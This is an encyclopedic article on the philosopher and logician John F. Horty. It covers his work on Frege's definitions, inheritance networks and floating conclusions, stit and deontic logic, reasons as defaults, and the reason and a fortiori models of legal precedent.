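# John F. Horty: philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Maryland

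## Who is John Horty, and where did he train and work?

John F. (Jeff) Horty is a philosopher and logician at the University of Maryland, College Park. He uses formal logic, including systems that artificial intelligence researchers developed, to study what people ought to do, how reasons combine and how past court decisions bind later courts. Logicians read his work on obligation and action, AI researchers his work on reasoning with rules that have exceptions, and legal theorists his work on precedent. Weiss (2024), in the university announcement *John Horty Named Distinguished University Professor*, counts him among the first philosophers to apply methods from computer science to questions about legal and moral reasoning.

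Horty has written four books: *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), on what agents ought to do; *Frege on Definitions* (2007), on meaning; *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), on how reasons interact; and *The Logic of Precedent*, on reasoning in the common law, which was forthcoming when Maryland honoured him in 2024.

He is a different person from the Pittsburgh lawyer John F. Horty, who pioneered computer searches of statutes around 1960. Bibliographies can confuse the two. One computer science database, in its entry *John F. Horty*, lists papers dating back to 1961 as the Maryland philosopher's work, about 25 years before his doctorate.

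### Obligation, defeasible reasoning and default rules

Most of Horty's work draws on a few ideas from logic. One is deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission. A deontic logic defines an act as permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it, so if you ought to post a letter, you are not permitted to leave it unposted. With O for "it ought to be that" and P for "it is permitted that", PA holds exactly when O¬A does not.

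Simple rules of this kind give odd results. In the standard systems, anything that follows logically from an obligatory act is also obligatory. Posting a letter entails posting it or burning it, so an obligation to post the letter implies an obligation to post it or burn it. Logicians call this Ross's paradox, after the Danish philosopher Alf Ross. In a review of Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic*, Bartha (2002) judged that the field had been in "moderate crisis" for some time, partly because early attempts to formalise obligation had produced so many stubborn puzzles of this sort.

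Defeasible reasoning is reasoning whose conclusions a person may have to withdraw when new information arrives. The philosopher John Pollock gives an example from perception in *Defeasible Reasoning*. Someone may believe that a wall is grey because it looks grey. If it then turns out that a coloured lamp is shining on the wall, the belief loses its support, although the wall looks the same as before. Classical logic doesn't allow conclusions to be withdrawn in this way because it is monotonic, which means that whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that contains it. Logics without this property are called "nonmonotonic".

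A default rule supports its conclusion unless something overrides it. The stock example is "birds fly", which *A Calculus for Inheritance in Monotonic Semantic Nets* (Thomason, Horty and Touretzky, 1987) cites as a generalisation that is true even though penguins do not fly. If all you know about Tweety is that it is a bird, the rule supports the conclusion that Tweety flies. If you then learn that Tweety is a penguin, you drop the conclusion but keep the rule, which still applies to robins.

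The computer scientist Raymond Reiter built a formal system, default logic, out of such rules. A theory in this logic consists of a set of established facts and a set of defaults. Each default has a prerequisite (Tweety is a bird), a condition that must be consistent with everything else the reasoner accepts (Tweety flies), and a conclusion, which in this example is the same as the condition. Unlike an ordinary universal statement, a default doesn't require anyone to list the penguins, ostriches and other exceptions in advance.

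Default rules interest philosophers because they behave much like everyday reasons. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, imagine someone persuading a friend to dine at a restaurant called Obelisk by mentioning its new chef and excellent reviews, and someone who believes raccoons have been in the back yard and points to the broken-into garbage and the tracks. Each consideration favours a conclusion without guaranteeing it, and a weightier one might defeat it. Horty wrote a book about this similarity between defaults and reasons. Thomason (2012), one of his regular co-authors, warned in a review titled *Reasons as Defaults* that the logic might still be too new for many philosophers to know it.

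### Oberlin and Pittsburgh

Horty earned a B.A. in philosophy and classics at Oberlin College and a Ph.D. in philosophy at the University of Pittsburgh in 1986. Two logicians at Pittsburgh in those years, Nuel Belnap and Richmond Thomason, worked on subjects that later became central to his research.

Belnap taught there from 1961 until he retired in 2011. According to the University of Pittsburgh's faculty page *Nuel Belnap*, his best-known work is on relevance logic, which he developed with Alan Ross Anderson. Relevance logic requires premises to bear on the conclusion. In classical logic a contradiction implies anything, so "it is raining and it is not raining" implies that the moon is made of cheese. Relevance logic blocks that inference. Belnap also wrote on the logic of questions and answers, contributed to two quite different theories of truth, and worked with Michael Perloff and Ming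 Xu on a logic of agency, in which an agent's choices help determine which of several possible futures occurs.

Thomason came to Pittsburgh in 1973 and held a professorship in philosophy and linguistics. He too worked on time with an open future. In his account, a sentence about tomorrow may be neither true nor false today, because the matter is not yet settled. During the 1980s he moved towards computer science and helped to found Pittsburgh's Intelligent Systems Program, which he co-directed from 1987 to 1994. Horty later wrote a series of papers with Thomason. His publication list on PhilPeople, a database of philosophers, also includes a chapter in a 1990 volume in Belnap's honour.

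### Frege and the problem of definitions

Horty's dissertation, *Some Aspects of Meaning in Non-Contingent Language* (1986), is a study of Gottlob Frege (1848–1925), the German mathematician and philosopher who founded modern logic. Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense, which is why people had to discover that they name the same object.

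Later philosophers often explained sense through possible worlds, the different ways things might have been. On this approach, roughly, two sentences have the same meaning if they are true in the same worlds. This works fairly well for contingent matters such as the weather, but it fails for a non-contingent language such as that of mathematics, where no truth could have been otherwise. "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes" are both true in every possible world, so the approach gives them the same meaning, though they plainly mean different things. Horty set out to interpret Frege in a framework that would still work for non-contingent languages.

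The first half of the dissertation is about when two expressions have the same sense. Horty argued against looking for a single relation of synonymy and instead proposed several relations of "meaning congruence", some stricter than others. He claimed that Frege was also committed to this flexible approach. His evidence was that Frege's standards for sameness of sense were strongly psychological. This led him to a problem about defined words, which he took up again in a 1993 article and then in *Frege on Definitions*.

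A stipulative definition gives a new word the sense of an existing phrase by decree. For example, a mathematician might stipulate that "prime" means "whole number greater than 1 that no whole number divides except 1 and itself". Frege required such words to be eliminable, meaning that anyone could replace the word with the phrase without changing the thought a sentence expresses. But in a manuscript published after his death, he also held that definitions can be fruitful. These two claims are hard to reconcile. If "prime" has exactly the sense of the longer phrase, then every thought that uses the word was already available, and defining it should not help anyone think.

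Frege's psychological standard makes this worse. Roughly, two sentences share a sense only if anyone who understands both must see at once that they are true or false together. Sentences with defined terms easily fail that test. A student can use the integral sign fluently and still need time and paper to recognise that a sentence containing it is equivalent to the same sentence with the definition written out in terms of limits and sums. The two sentences then have different senses by Frege's test, even though the definition gives them the same sense.

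Horty's solution starts from the fact that people think in signs, either words or some inner notation, and have limited memory and processing speed. Two signs can have the same sense even though one is much harder to use. A short sign lets a thinker hold a complicated content in mind and unpack it when needed. For example, let f₁(x) abbreviate x × x, let f₂(x) abbreviate f₁(x) × f₁(x), and so on, with each new symbol using the previous one twice. The tenth symbol is about as short as the first, but written out in full it contains 1,024 occurrences of x. Such abbreviations are eliminable in principle, but people could not do much mathematics without them.

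Horty treats the sense of an expression as a procedure for finding what the expression refers to. A defined word then works like a subroutine in a computer program, a named block of instructions that the main program can call without repeating them.

Horty uses the same model to address a second difficulty in Frege. Frege held that each part of a complete expression contributes a sense and that these combine into the sense of the whole, so that "the square of 3" gets its sense from "the square of" and "3". He also held that people can understand certain incomplete expressions, such as "the square of", only by first understanding complete expressions that contain them. Together the two claims seem circular, since the whole and the part each depend on the other. Horty argues that senses can mirror grammatical structure only if defined expressions and incomplete expressions have senses of their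 own. He rejects the alternative of explaining such expressions only through the longer expressions that contain them. To model what these independent senses might be, he draws on the theory of programming languages, where a function such as squaring is an object in its own right, separate from any number it is later applied to.

A sceptic about Frege can accept much of this and still ask what senses contribute. If a definition helps because the sign is short, then signs and the facts they are about may be enough to explain the benefit. And a procedure in a computer is a string of instructions, which does not obviously connect a word to anything outside the machine. The objection has some force against the second half of the project, the claim that senses are procedures. It is much weaker against the answer to the original puzzle, because limits of memory explain why definitions help whether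 or not senses exist.

### Maryland

Sources differ on when Horty came to Maryland after his doctorate. Weiss gives 1990, as does UMIACS (2024), the university's Institute for Advanced Computer Studies, in its reprint of a ceremony programme. But the title page of *A Clash of Intuitions*, a 1987 conference paper by Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, already lists his address as Maryland's philosophy department. He evidently had some position there by then, and 1990 may mark the start of a more permanent one.

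Little evidence suggests that he held a post at Carnegie Mellon University in between. The 1987 report by Thomason and colleagues lists Carnegie Mellon's computer science department beneath all three authors' names. But in the conference paper, only David Touretzky gave that department as his address, and Thomason gave Pittsburgh's linguistics department, so the name on the report probably shows which institution produced it. By 1991 Horty was publishing from Maryland's computing institute, the address he gave in Touretzky, Thomason and Horty's *A Skeptic's Menagerie*.

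He has worked in both fields since. He is a professor of philosophy, with affiliate appointments in the institute and the computer science department, and he chaired the philosophy department from 2009 to 2012. He was also a fellow at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS) in 2011–12. The centre's list of publications from the fellowship, CASBS's *John Horty*, includes *Reasons as Defaults*, as well as an article on legal precedent written with the AI and law researcher Trevor Bench-Capon and an appreciation of Pollock's work written with Henry Prakken. Horty has also held a visiting fellowship at the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Studies, three fellowships from the National Endowment for the Humanities and several grants from the National Science Foundation.

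In April 2022 the university announced that he had won a Humboldt Research Award. Weiss (2022) explains in *Philosophy Professor Receives Humboldt Research Award* that Germany's Humboldt Foundation gives the award for a scholar's record to date and invites winners to spend up to a year working with colleagues in Germany. The foundation lists his award under its 2021 programme and dates the start of his sponsorship to 20 December 2022. His nominator proposed that he spend the stay on models of normative reasoning (reasoning about what one ought to do) in ethics, law and AI.

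Maryland named him a Distinguished University Professor in August 2024, the highest academic honour it gives its faculty, and celebrated the appointment at a convocation on 18 September. The programme, which UMIACS reproduces, includes tributes to him. Stephanie Shonekan, the dean of his college, described him as perhaps the leading philosophical expert on AI and its ethical consequences. Sarah Lawsky, then a vice dean at Northwestern University's law school, called him the "single most important and influential scholar" working where logic and law meet. By then he was also directing the development of a bachelor's degree in AI, based in the philosophy department.

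## What did he do with AI researchers and logicians on inference, action and obligation?

Horty's early work at Maryland dealt with a problem AI programmers had met when trying to store everyday knowledge. An inheritance network is a diagram of categories and their usual properties, which a program can use to infer an individual's properties. If one link runs from Clyde to "elephant" and another from "elephant" to "grey", the program infers that Clyde is grey. ML Anthology, an online index of AI papers, lists five conference papers that Horty wrote with Richmond Thomason between 1987 and 1991, most of them on such networks. David Touretzky co-wrote three of the five.

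### Inheritance networks

Exceptions make these inferences harder. Suppose Clyde is a royal elephant, and royal elephants are not grey. Early programs often followed the shortest path through the diagram. The path from Clyde through "royal elephant" to "not grey" has two links, while the path through "royal elephant" and "elephant" to "grey" has three, so the program correctly concludes that Clyde is not grey. But if someone adds a direct link from Clyde to "elephant", which is true but redundant, each answer is two links away and the method fails. Touretzky and colleagues preferred to let information about a subclass override information about the larger class, whatever the length of the path.

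That principle doesn't help when neither category contains the other. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A credulous reasoner tries to conclude as much as possible, so it builds two sets of conclusions, called extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. A sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion about his pacifism. Touretzky's earlier system was credulous, but the theory that he, Horty and Thomason presented in 1987 was sceptical. It always produced a single extension, and they expected its algorithms to be simpler and faster.

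There were several versions of scepticism, which can give different results if we add to the network that pacifists tend to be anti-military, that football fans tend not to be, and that Nixon is a football fan. The 1987 theory leaves his pacifism open, so it has no accepted argument that he is anti-military. Nothing then counters the argument from football, so under the theory he is not anti-military. Touretzky and colleagues saw a case for more caution. Nixon might be a pacifist, so he might be anti-military, and a sceptic could reserve judgement on both questions.

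They also found that two networks of the same shape could prompt different intuitions. If Clyde is both a royal elephant and an African elephant, he still seems not to be grey, because African elephants are grey only because they are elephants. George is both a marine and a chaplain. Men usually drink beer and chaplains usually don't, but whether George does is less clear than Clyde's color, since marines may drink more than other men. The 1987 theory treats the two cases alike. Examples like these led the three to suggest that there might be no single best system, much as there are alternative logics.

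### Floating conclusions

When the sceptical theory was first presented, the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg raised an objection from the audience, as Horty (2002) recalls in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*. Suppose Quakers tend to be doves and Republicans tend to be hawks, and that doves and hawks both hold extreme views on military force. Then Nixon is politically extreme in both extensions. Ginsberg thought that even a sceptic should accept this conclusion. The 1987 theory did not allow it, because the theory allowed a conclusion only when it also allowed a particular argument for it, and here it allowed neither argument. Other researchers later gave the name "floating conclusions" to results that every extension supports, but by different and conflicting arguments.

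Fifteen years later, Horty replied with a story about a man who wants to put a large deposit on a yacht. The narrator's parents are dying, and each has half a million dollars to leave. He will lose the deposit unless he inherits from at least one of them. His brother, who has never been known to be wrong, writes that Father will leave his money to the brother and Mother will leave hers to the narrator. His equally reliable sister writes that Mother will leave her money to the sister and Father will leave his to the narrator. The siblings contradict each other, but on either account the narrator inherits half a million dollars.

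Horty thinks it reasonable not to pay the deposit. At least one sibling is wrong, so both might be, and perhaps Father's money will go to the brother and Mother's to the sister. He asks the reader to imagine that only the brother's letter has arrived, in which case it would be reasonable to expect the money. If the sister's letter can legitimately reduce that confidence, a floating conclusion is less secure than one that rests on a single unopposed argument, and a sceptic may accept only the second kind.

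He also explains why floating conclusions look so safe. They resemble reasoning by cases, in which A must be true because B or C is true and A follows from each. But that reasoning needs the premise that B or C is true. Accepting a floating conclusion in the same way means assuming that one of the extensions is correct, and Horty sees no reason why a sceptic always should. A Quaker Republican, for example, might be a moderate. Someone who works in College Park, Maryland, and whose spouse works in Alexandria, Virginia, might live in neither place, because Washington is within easy reach of both.

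One objection is to the way Horty translates the letters into logic. If each letter counts as two claims, one about each parent, there are four extensions instead of two. In one of them the narrator inherits nothing, so the floating conclusion disappears. Horty calls this "wishful formalization", since it adjusts the input until the logic gives the desired output. Another objection is that the example relies on the size of the deposit. Many people would risk one dollar on the same evidence. Horty finds this intriguing, but points out that it would change the purpose of such a logic, which would have to grade conclusions by their support instead of sorting them into those that follow and those that don't.

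The yacht story is less decisive if we assign probabilities. Suppose each sibling is wrong once in a hundred letters, independently of the other. After the brother's letter alone, the chance of inheriting nothing is at most about 1 in 100. After both letters, on a simple calculation, the chance that both siblings are wrong is about 1 in 200. So the sister's letter need not lower the narrator's confidence, unless the clash makes him doubt that his siblings are as reliable as he thought, as it probably would in real life.

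Horty claimed only that a sceptic can coherently withhold judgement. Prakken (2002), in *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning*, replied that the counterexamples improve understanding of the pattern without showing it to be invalid. *On floating conclusions*, a later paper from Utrecht, accepts such conclusions by default but allows reasons to reject them in particular cases. That fits the examples well, because whether to accept the conclusion often depends on knowledge of the subject. Horty himself would conclude that a woman who works in Vancouver and whose husband lives in Toronto lives in one of those cities, since nobody could commute to both from somewhere in between.

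### Stit logic

Horty worked with Nuel Belnap on what it means for an agent to do something. Belnap's logic of agency, stit logic, is named after its central phrase, "the agent sees to it that". It describes an action by what the agent brings about, so "Ann closes the door" becomes "Ann sees to it that the door is closed".

The logic represents time as a tree. Each point is a moment, with one past behind it and possibly several futures ahead. A history is a complete path through the tree, representing one possible course of events. Sentences are true or false relative to both a moment and a history, because when the future is open, "the bell will ring" may be true on one history and false on another.

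At each moment, an agent's choices divide the histories that pass through it into groups. By choosing, the agent narrows the future to one group but usually can't select a single history within it. Suppose Ann can press a doorbell or leave it alone. If she presses it, the possible histories are h₁, on which the bell rings, and h₂, on which the battery is flat. If she doesn't, the only history is h₃, on which the bell stays silent. Pressing the bell is then the choice {h₁, h₂}, and leaving it alone is the choice {h₃}.

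Two conditions keep the picture coherent. First, agents cannot choose now between histories that separate only later. Second, when several agents choose at the same moment, every combination of their choices must be possible, so no agent's choice can remove an option that another has at that moment.

Horty and Belnap (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, defined an operator with two requirements. An agent deliberatively sees to it that A, at a moment m and on a history h, when:

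1. A is true on every history in the group that the agent chooses on h.
2. A is false on at least one other history through m.

On h₁, Ann sees to it that someone presses the bell, because someone presses it on both h₁ and h₂ but not on h₃. She does not see to it that the bell rings, although it rings on h₁, because her choice left open h₂, where it does not ring. The second requirement excludes things that would have been true whatever she did, such as 2 + 2 = 4.

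The same operator can be used to define ability. Ann is able to see to it that A if she does so on some history through the present moment. By this definition, she can press the bell but can't guarantee that it rings.

### What an agent ought to do

In *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), Horty used stit logic to show that what an agent ought to do is not the same as what ought to be the case about the agent's actions. Philosophers had often assumed that the two were the same, so that "Ann ought to pay her debt" means that it ought to be the case that Ann pays her debt. Stit logic let Horty state this assumption precisely.

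The argument depends on a definition of what ought to be. In one definition, which Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10* sets out for students, something ought to be the case if it is true on all the ideal histories. Horty instead gives each history a value. In a simple case with finitely many histories, the ideal ones are those with the highest value.

Now suppose an agent has $5 and can keep it or stake it on a gamble that ends with $10 or nothing. The histories have these values:

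| Choice | Possible final amounts |
|---|---|
| Gamble | $10 or $0 |
| Keep the money | $5 |

The best history is the one that ends with $10, and on that history the agent gambles. So it ought to be the case that the agent gambles. But it would be odd to tell him that he has a duty to gamble, since he can't choose to win and gambling may leave him with nothing.

Horty's alternative compares choices instead of individual histories. In *Agency and obligation*, Horty (1996) had already borrowed dominance from the study of decisions under uncertainty for this purpose. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018) state the rule compactly in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*. A choice K′ is at least as good as a choice K when no history in K has a higher value than any history in K′. K′ is strictly better if it is at least as good as K and K is not at least as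 good as K′. A choice is optimal if no other choice is strictly better. The agent ought to see to it that A when every optimal choice guarantees A.

Neither gambling nor keeping the $5 is at least as good as the other, because a losing bet leaves the agent with $0 and a winning bet with $10. Both choices are therefore optimal, and the agent has no duty to gamble and no duty to refrain. If a losing bet returned the $5 stake, gambling would be strictly better and the agent ought to gamble.

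The rule is cautious because it ignores probability. If the chance of winning were 99 per cent, the gamble would be worth $9.90 on average, but the agent would still have no duty to take it. Many people would want a theory of rational choice to recommend the gamble. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) extends the framework with probabilities that represent what the agent believes. The cautious rule is still enough for Horty's argument against the old assumption, which requires only one case in which the best outcome involves an act that the agent has no duty to perform.

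The new operator is still subject to Ross's paradox. If every optimal choice guarantees that Ann posts a letter, every optimal choice also guarantees that she posts it or burns it.

### Obligation and ignorance

In the gamble above, the future is open when the agent chooses. A different difficulty arises when the facts are already fixed but the agent doesn't know them. Someone places a coin on a table and covers it. The agent may bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet pays €10 and an incorrect one pays nothing. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) describes three versions of this puzzle from Horty, which differ in what the agent gets for refraining.

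| Payment for refraining | What the 2001 theory implies | Why that seems wrong |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | The agent knows that he ought to gamble | He might end with nothing |
| €10 | The agent has no duty to refrain | Refraining secures the top prize without risk |
| €0 | The agent knows that he ought to win | He doesn't know which bet would win |

In the €5 version, betting on heads is the only optimal choice if the coin is heads up, and betting on tails is the only optimal choice if it is tails up. Either way the agent ought to place a bet, and since he can work this out without seeing the coin, he knows that he ought to gamble. In the €10 version, the correct bet pays as much as refraining, so both are optimal and under the theory he has no duty to refrain. The €0 version conflicts with the principle that "ought" implies "can", at least if "can" means being able to do something knowingly.

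Horty's reply depends on a distinction between types and tokens of action. Opening a window is a type of action, and opening the bedroom window at eight o'clock on Monday is a token of it. In *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (2017), Horty and his Maryland colleague Eric Pacuit added types to stit logic and used them to define what an agent does knowingly. Betting on heads is the same type of action whether the coin lies heads or tails up, though the bet wins only if it lies heads up. An agent who bets on heads and happens to win has seen to it that he wins, but has not done so knowingly.

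Horty then applied types to obligation in *Epistemic Oughts in Stit Semantics* (2019), where a type of action is judged by its outcome in every situation the agent can't rule out. With the payoff for a heads-up coin listed first and a tails-up coin second, betting on heads pays (€10, €0) and betting on tails pays (€0, €10). If refraining pays (€5, €5), it is better than either bet in one case and worse in the other, so the agent has no duty to gamble. If refraining pays (€10, €10), it is never worse than either bet and sometimes better, so the agent ought to refrain. If refraining pays (€0, €0), the agent ought to bet, but neither bet guarantees a win, so the supposed duty to win no longer follows.

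Broersen and Ramírez Abarca accept these verdicts but think Horty's models are too restrictive. The models require knowledge to attach to moments alone, so the ordinary knowledge operator can't express an agent's knowledge of which action he is performing. They also require the same action types to be available at moments the agent can't tell apart, which is hard to capture in a finite set of axioms. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca's alternative keeps Horty's 2001 "ought" as an objective one and adds a subjective "ought" that depends on what the agent knows. If the coin is heads up, the agent objectively ought to bet on heads but has no subjective duty to do so. A later paper, *Doing Without Action Types*, also argues that stit logic can handle knowledge without types.

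Both approaches solve the puzzles, so the dispute is mainly about which formal tools are best. The version without types has the advantage of a complete set of axioms. It still has to match the situation in which the agent bets on heads and wins with the one in which he bets on heads and loses, and it does so by stipulating that the agent can't tell them apart. Horty's types offer an explanation for the match, which is that the agent is doing the same kind of thing in both situations.

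### New options and existing plans

The agent in the coin puzzles lacks information, and Horty's work with the computer scientist Martha Pollack concerns agents who also lack time and computing power. The philosopher Michael Bratman had argued that such agents depend on their existing intentions to limit what they need to think about. Someone who has decided to spend the morning in town, for example, does not reconsider every possible way to spend it.

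Horty and Pollack (2001), in *Evaluating new options in the context of existing plans*, studied how an artificial agent in a changing environment could evaluate an option against the plans it already has, whereas standard theories of rational choice evaluate each option in isolation. For example, a shop visit worth $6 to the agent doesn't justify a $10 fare to town, but it is worth making if the agent already plans to go to town, because the visit adds no fare.

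## How did he get from default rules to legal precedent?

Horty came to legal precedent through moral dilemmas, situations in which someone has two obligations and cannot meet both. Suppose Ann has promised to have lunch with one friend in Baltimore and with another in Washington on the same day. Standard deontic logics rule out such conflicts. In these logics, if Ann ought to be in Baltimore at noon, it can't also be true that she ought not to be there. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had argued against this assumption but only briefly sketched a logic without it.

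In an article that PhilPeople dates to 1994, Horty built on van Fraassen's sketch and argued that AI researchers working on nonmonotonic logic had already met some of the same problems. Ann's promises conflict, like the two defaults about Nixon's pacifism, so there are two extensions, one in which she goes to Baltimore and one in which she goes to Washington. If Ann ought to do whatever at least one extension supports, she has both obligations and the logic stays consistent. Horty also saw a parallel between exceptions to default rules and conditional obligations, such as a duty to keep a lunch date unless someone is drowning nearby.

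Courts face similar conflicts, since one past case may favour the plaintiff and another the defendant. In 1999 Horty published a paper on precedent, deontic logic and inheritance in the proceedings of the International Conference on AI and Law. He started from the work of Kevin Ashley, who had helped to build HYPO and CATO, programs that generate arguments about a new case by comparing its legally significant facts with those of past cases. Horty restated a simplified version of Ashley's account in a deontic logic that allows norms to conflict. He then used ideas from his research on inheritance networks to represent more elaborate arguments.

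In 2004 Horty defended what he then called the result model of precedent and now calls the a fortiori model. On this view, a precedent binds a later court only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander had objected to the model, and one obvious difficulty is how to tell which of two cases is stronger. Horty took an answer from AI and law. A new case is at least as strong for the winning side if it has every factor that favoured that side in the precedent and no additional factor against it, so nobody has to assign weights to the factors.

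Horty developed his general theory of reasons and his theory of precedent at the same time. He had been publishing on precedent for 13 years when his book *Reasons as Defaults* appeared in 2012.

### Reasons as premises of default rules

Horty (2007) set out the theory of reasons in an article with the same title as the later book. On this theory, a reason is the premise of a default rule that applies in the circumstances. The fact that Tweety is a bird is a reason to conclude that Tweety flies, because a default rule leads from the first claim to the second.

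To say which reasons prevail, Horty added a priority ordering to Reiter's default logic. A theory then has three parts: a set W of established facts, a set D of defaults, and an ordering in which δ₁ < δ₂ means that δ₂ has higher priority. The priority may come from the greater reliability of a source, the authority of whoever gave an order, or the fact that one rule is about a more specific category. A scenario is a set of defaults that a reasoner might rely on. Relative to a scenario, a default binds when it meets three conditions, which Horty sets out in the slides for a talk, *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*:

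1. It is triggered: its premise follows from W and the conclusions of the defaults in the scenario.
2. It is not conflicted: W and those conclusions do not imply the opposite of its own conclusion.
3. It is not defeated: no triggered default with higher priority supports a contrary conclusion.

A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that bind relative to it. Suppose we know that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins are birds. Let δ₁ be "birds fly" and δ₂ be "penguins don't fly", with δ₁ < δ₂. There are four possible scenarios. The empty scenario is unstable because it leaves out δ₂, which binds. The scenario containing only δ₁ is unstable because δ₂ defeats δ₁. The scenario containing both is unstable because they contradict each other, so both are conflicted. Only the scenario containing just δ₂ is stable, so we conclude that Tweety doesn't fly.

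Besides stability, Horty requires that a chain of reasoning begin from the established facts, because a default that leads from A to A would be stable by supporting itself. Some sets of defaults have no stable scenario, and others, like the Nixon example, have several.

One reason can also exclude another, which is different from outweighing it. Suppose an object looks red, but a friend who is more reliable than your eyes says it isn't. The friend's word outweighs the appearance and supports the conclusion that the object is not red. Now suppose instead that you have taken a drug that makes everything look red. The object's appearance is no longer a reason to think it red, but the drug gives you no reason to think it is some other colour. Horty represents this with a default whose conclusion is that another default is "out", meaning that it can't be triggered. If you then took an antidote,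 the default about the drug would itself be excluded, and the appearance would count as a reason again.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz had described the same pattern in practical decisions. In his example, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school and has promised to consider only the boy's interests. The school offers a good education, but sending him there might undermine support for public education. Because of his promise, Colin must set aside the effect on public education, however important it is.

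Several philosophers treated exclusion as an extreme loss of weight. Horty had earlier done so too, counting a default as excluded if its priority fell below a threshold. He came to doubt this because of cases like one in which a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders the soldier not to, and a colonel tells the soldier to ignore the major. If the colonel's order worked by pushing the major's below a threshold, the captain's lower-ranking order would be excluded too, but the soldier should now obey the captain. In other cases the weaker reason should also be excluded. For example, if a mathematician is too unreliable to trust, so is a less reliable colleague. Horty's revised theory can represent both cases because it treats the exclusion of weaker reasons as an extra assumption that applies only where it makes sense.

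The idea that one reason can undercut another without supporting the opposite conclusion owes much to John Pollock, about whom Horty wrote an appreciation with the AI researcher Henry Prakken. But Horty disagreed with Pollock's view that a weaker reason could never undercut a stronger one, citing how standards of evidence vary in law. He tentatively suggested that a default could include its own protection against exclusion, for cases such as military orders, where a junior officer shouldn't be able to cancel a senior officer's command.

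Horty applied the theory to an argument in ethics. Jonathan Dancy had argued that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one situation and not in another, and that morality therefore does not depend on general principles. In the drug example, looking red is likewise a reason in one setting and not in the other, even though the system is made entirely of general rules. So the variation alone doesn't establish Dancy's conclusion.

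Thomason thought the book raised the philosophical discussion of reasons to a new level of clarity, but noted two gaps. The first is how people learn defaults. A penguin is an exception to "birds fly", not evidence against it, and nobody had a good account of how to tell exceptions from counterevidence. The second is how defaults guide plans. When reasons support several plans, a sceptic keeps only what the plans have in common, which may not be a plan. In Ann's case, a sceptic might have her attend neither lunch.

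### A precedent as a ranking of reasons

In 2011 Horty published the first version of the reason model. Its central idea came from the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, who had proposed in 2005 that a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in a particular case, which later courts must treat as correct. Horty made this proposal mathematically precise, using factors from AI and law research. He published one account in a law journal and another, *Reasons and precedent*, at that year's AI and law conference in Pittsburgh. In 2012 he and Trevor Bench-Capon published an article relating the model to earlier AI research. Bench-Capon had worked in 1999 on using past decisions to order sets of factors.

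The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* illustrates Lamond's approach with a dispute over a trust. A trustee wrongly transfers trust property to someone who pays nothing for it and doesn't know about the breach. The court orders her to return it because it was trust property, the transfer was a breach of trust, and she hadn't paid. A later court can't let another recipient keep such property just because he acted in good faith, since the first recipient did too and lost. But it may distinguish the precedent, which means reaching a different result, if he relied on the gift, perhaps by using it as security for a loan, because the first court did not consider that fact.

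In Horty's model a precedent consists of facts, a rule and an outcome, written ⟨X, r, s⟩. X is the set of factors present, s is the winning side, and r is a rule that leads from a reason R to a decision for s. R consists of some or all of the factors in X that favour s. The decision gives R, and any larger set of factors for s that includes R, priority over every reason for the losing side that was present in X.

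A case base is consistent if its decisions never rank the same two reasons in opposite orders. A court facing a new case may make any decision that keeps the case base consistent when added to it. If only one outcome does so, the court must choose it.

Horty illustrates the model with two parents, Jo and Jack, who agree to treat each other's decisions as precedents. Emma, who is nine, has done her chores and homework but not finished her dinner. She asks to stay up and watch television, and Jo agrees because Emma is nine. The next night Max, who is twelve, asks Jack the same thing. Max has also done his chores and not finished his dinner, but he hasn't done his homework, so Jack refuses.

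Suppose that being at least nine and having done one's chores count in favour of staying up, while unfinished dinner and unfinished homework count against it. In deciding Emma's case, Jo ranks age above unfinished dinner. In deciding Max's, Jack ranks unfinished homework above both age and chores. Jack may refuse Max for this reason because the two rankings are compatible, since Emma had no unfinished homework for Jo to weigh. But if Jack had refused because of Max's unfinished dinner, he would have ranked it above age, contradicting Jo's decision.

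Suppose a third child, also nine, had no chores to do and hasn't finished dinner. Under the a fortiori model the parents may refuse to let this child stay up, because the child lacks one of the factors in Emma's favour and so has a weaker case. Under the reason model they must agree, because the only reason to refuse is the unfinished dinner, and Jo has already ranked age above it without relying on the chores. If Jo had let Emma stay up because she was nine and had done her chores, the parents would be free to refuse under both models. The a fortiori model is in effect the special case of the reason model in which every decision cites all the factors for the winning side.

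This difference makes a court's stated reason important. A short reason binds later courts more widely than a long one because more new cases will contain it, so a court has some power to extend its influence by giving a shorter reason. The importance of the stated reason also fits the attention lawyers pay to judicial opinions, which the a fortiori model leaves out.

### Strict rules and the freedom to distinguish

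Alexander and his co-author Emily Sherwin take the stricter view that a court deciding a case lays down a rule without exceptions. A later court must apply the rule wherever it fits, unless it has the authority to overrule the earlier decision and does so. Jo's rule would be that children aged nine or over can stay up. It fits Max, so Jack would have to let him stay up whether or not he had done his homework.

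The view preserves much of the usual purpose of rules, which is to make decisions predictable by treating a class of cases alike. Its main difficulty is that common law courts routinely distinguish precedents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, England's Court of Appeal could not overrule the House of Lords but could distinguish its decisions, even when a new case fell within the rule the Lords had stated.

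Raz, drawing on work by A. W. B. Simpson, described distinguishing as a limited power to modify rules. A court may only narrow an earlier rule, and the modified rule must still support the result in the original case and in any later case decided under it. Jack can therefore change Jo's rule to "children aged nine or over can stay up unless they have not done their homework". He can't replace it with "girls can stay up", because that would cover children the original rule did not, such as a seven-year-old girl. He also can't limit it to children who have finished dinner, because Emma had not.

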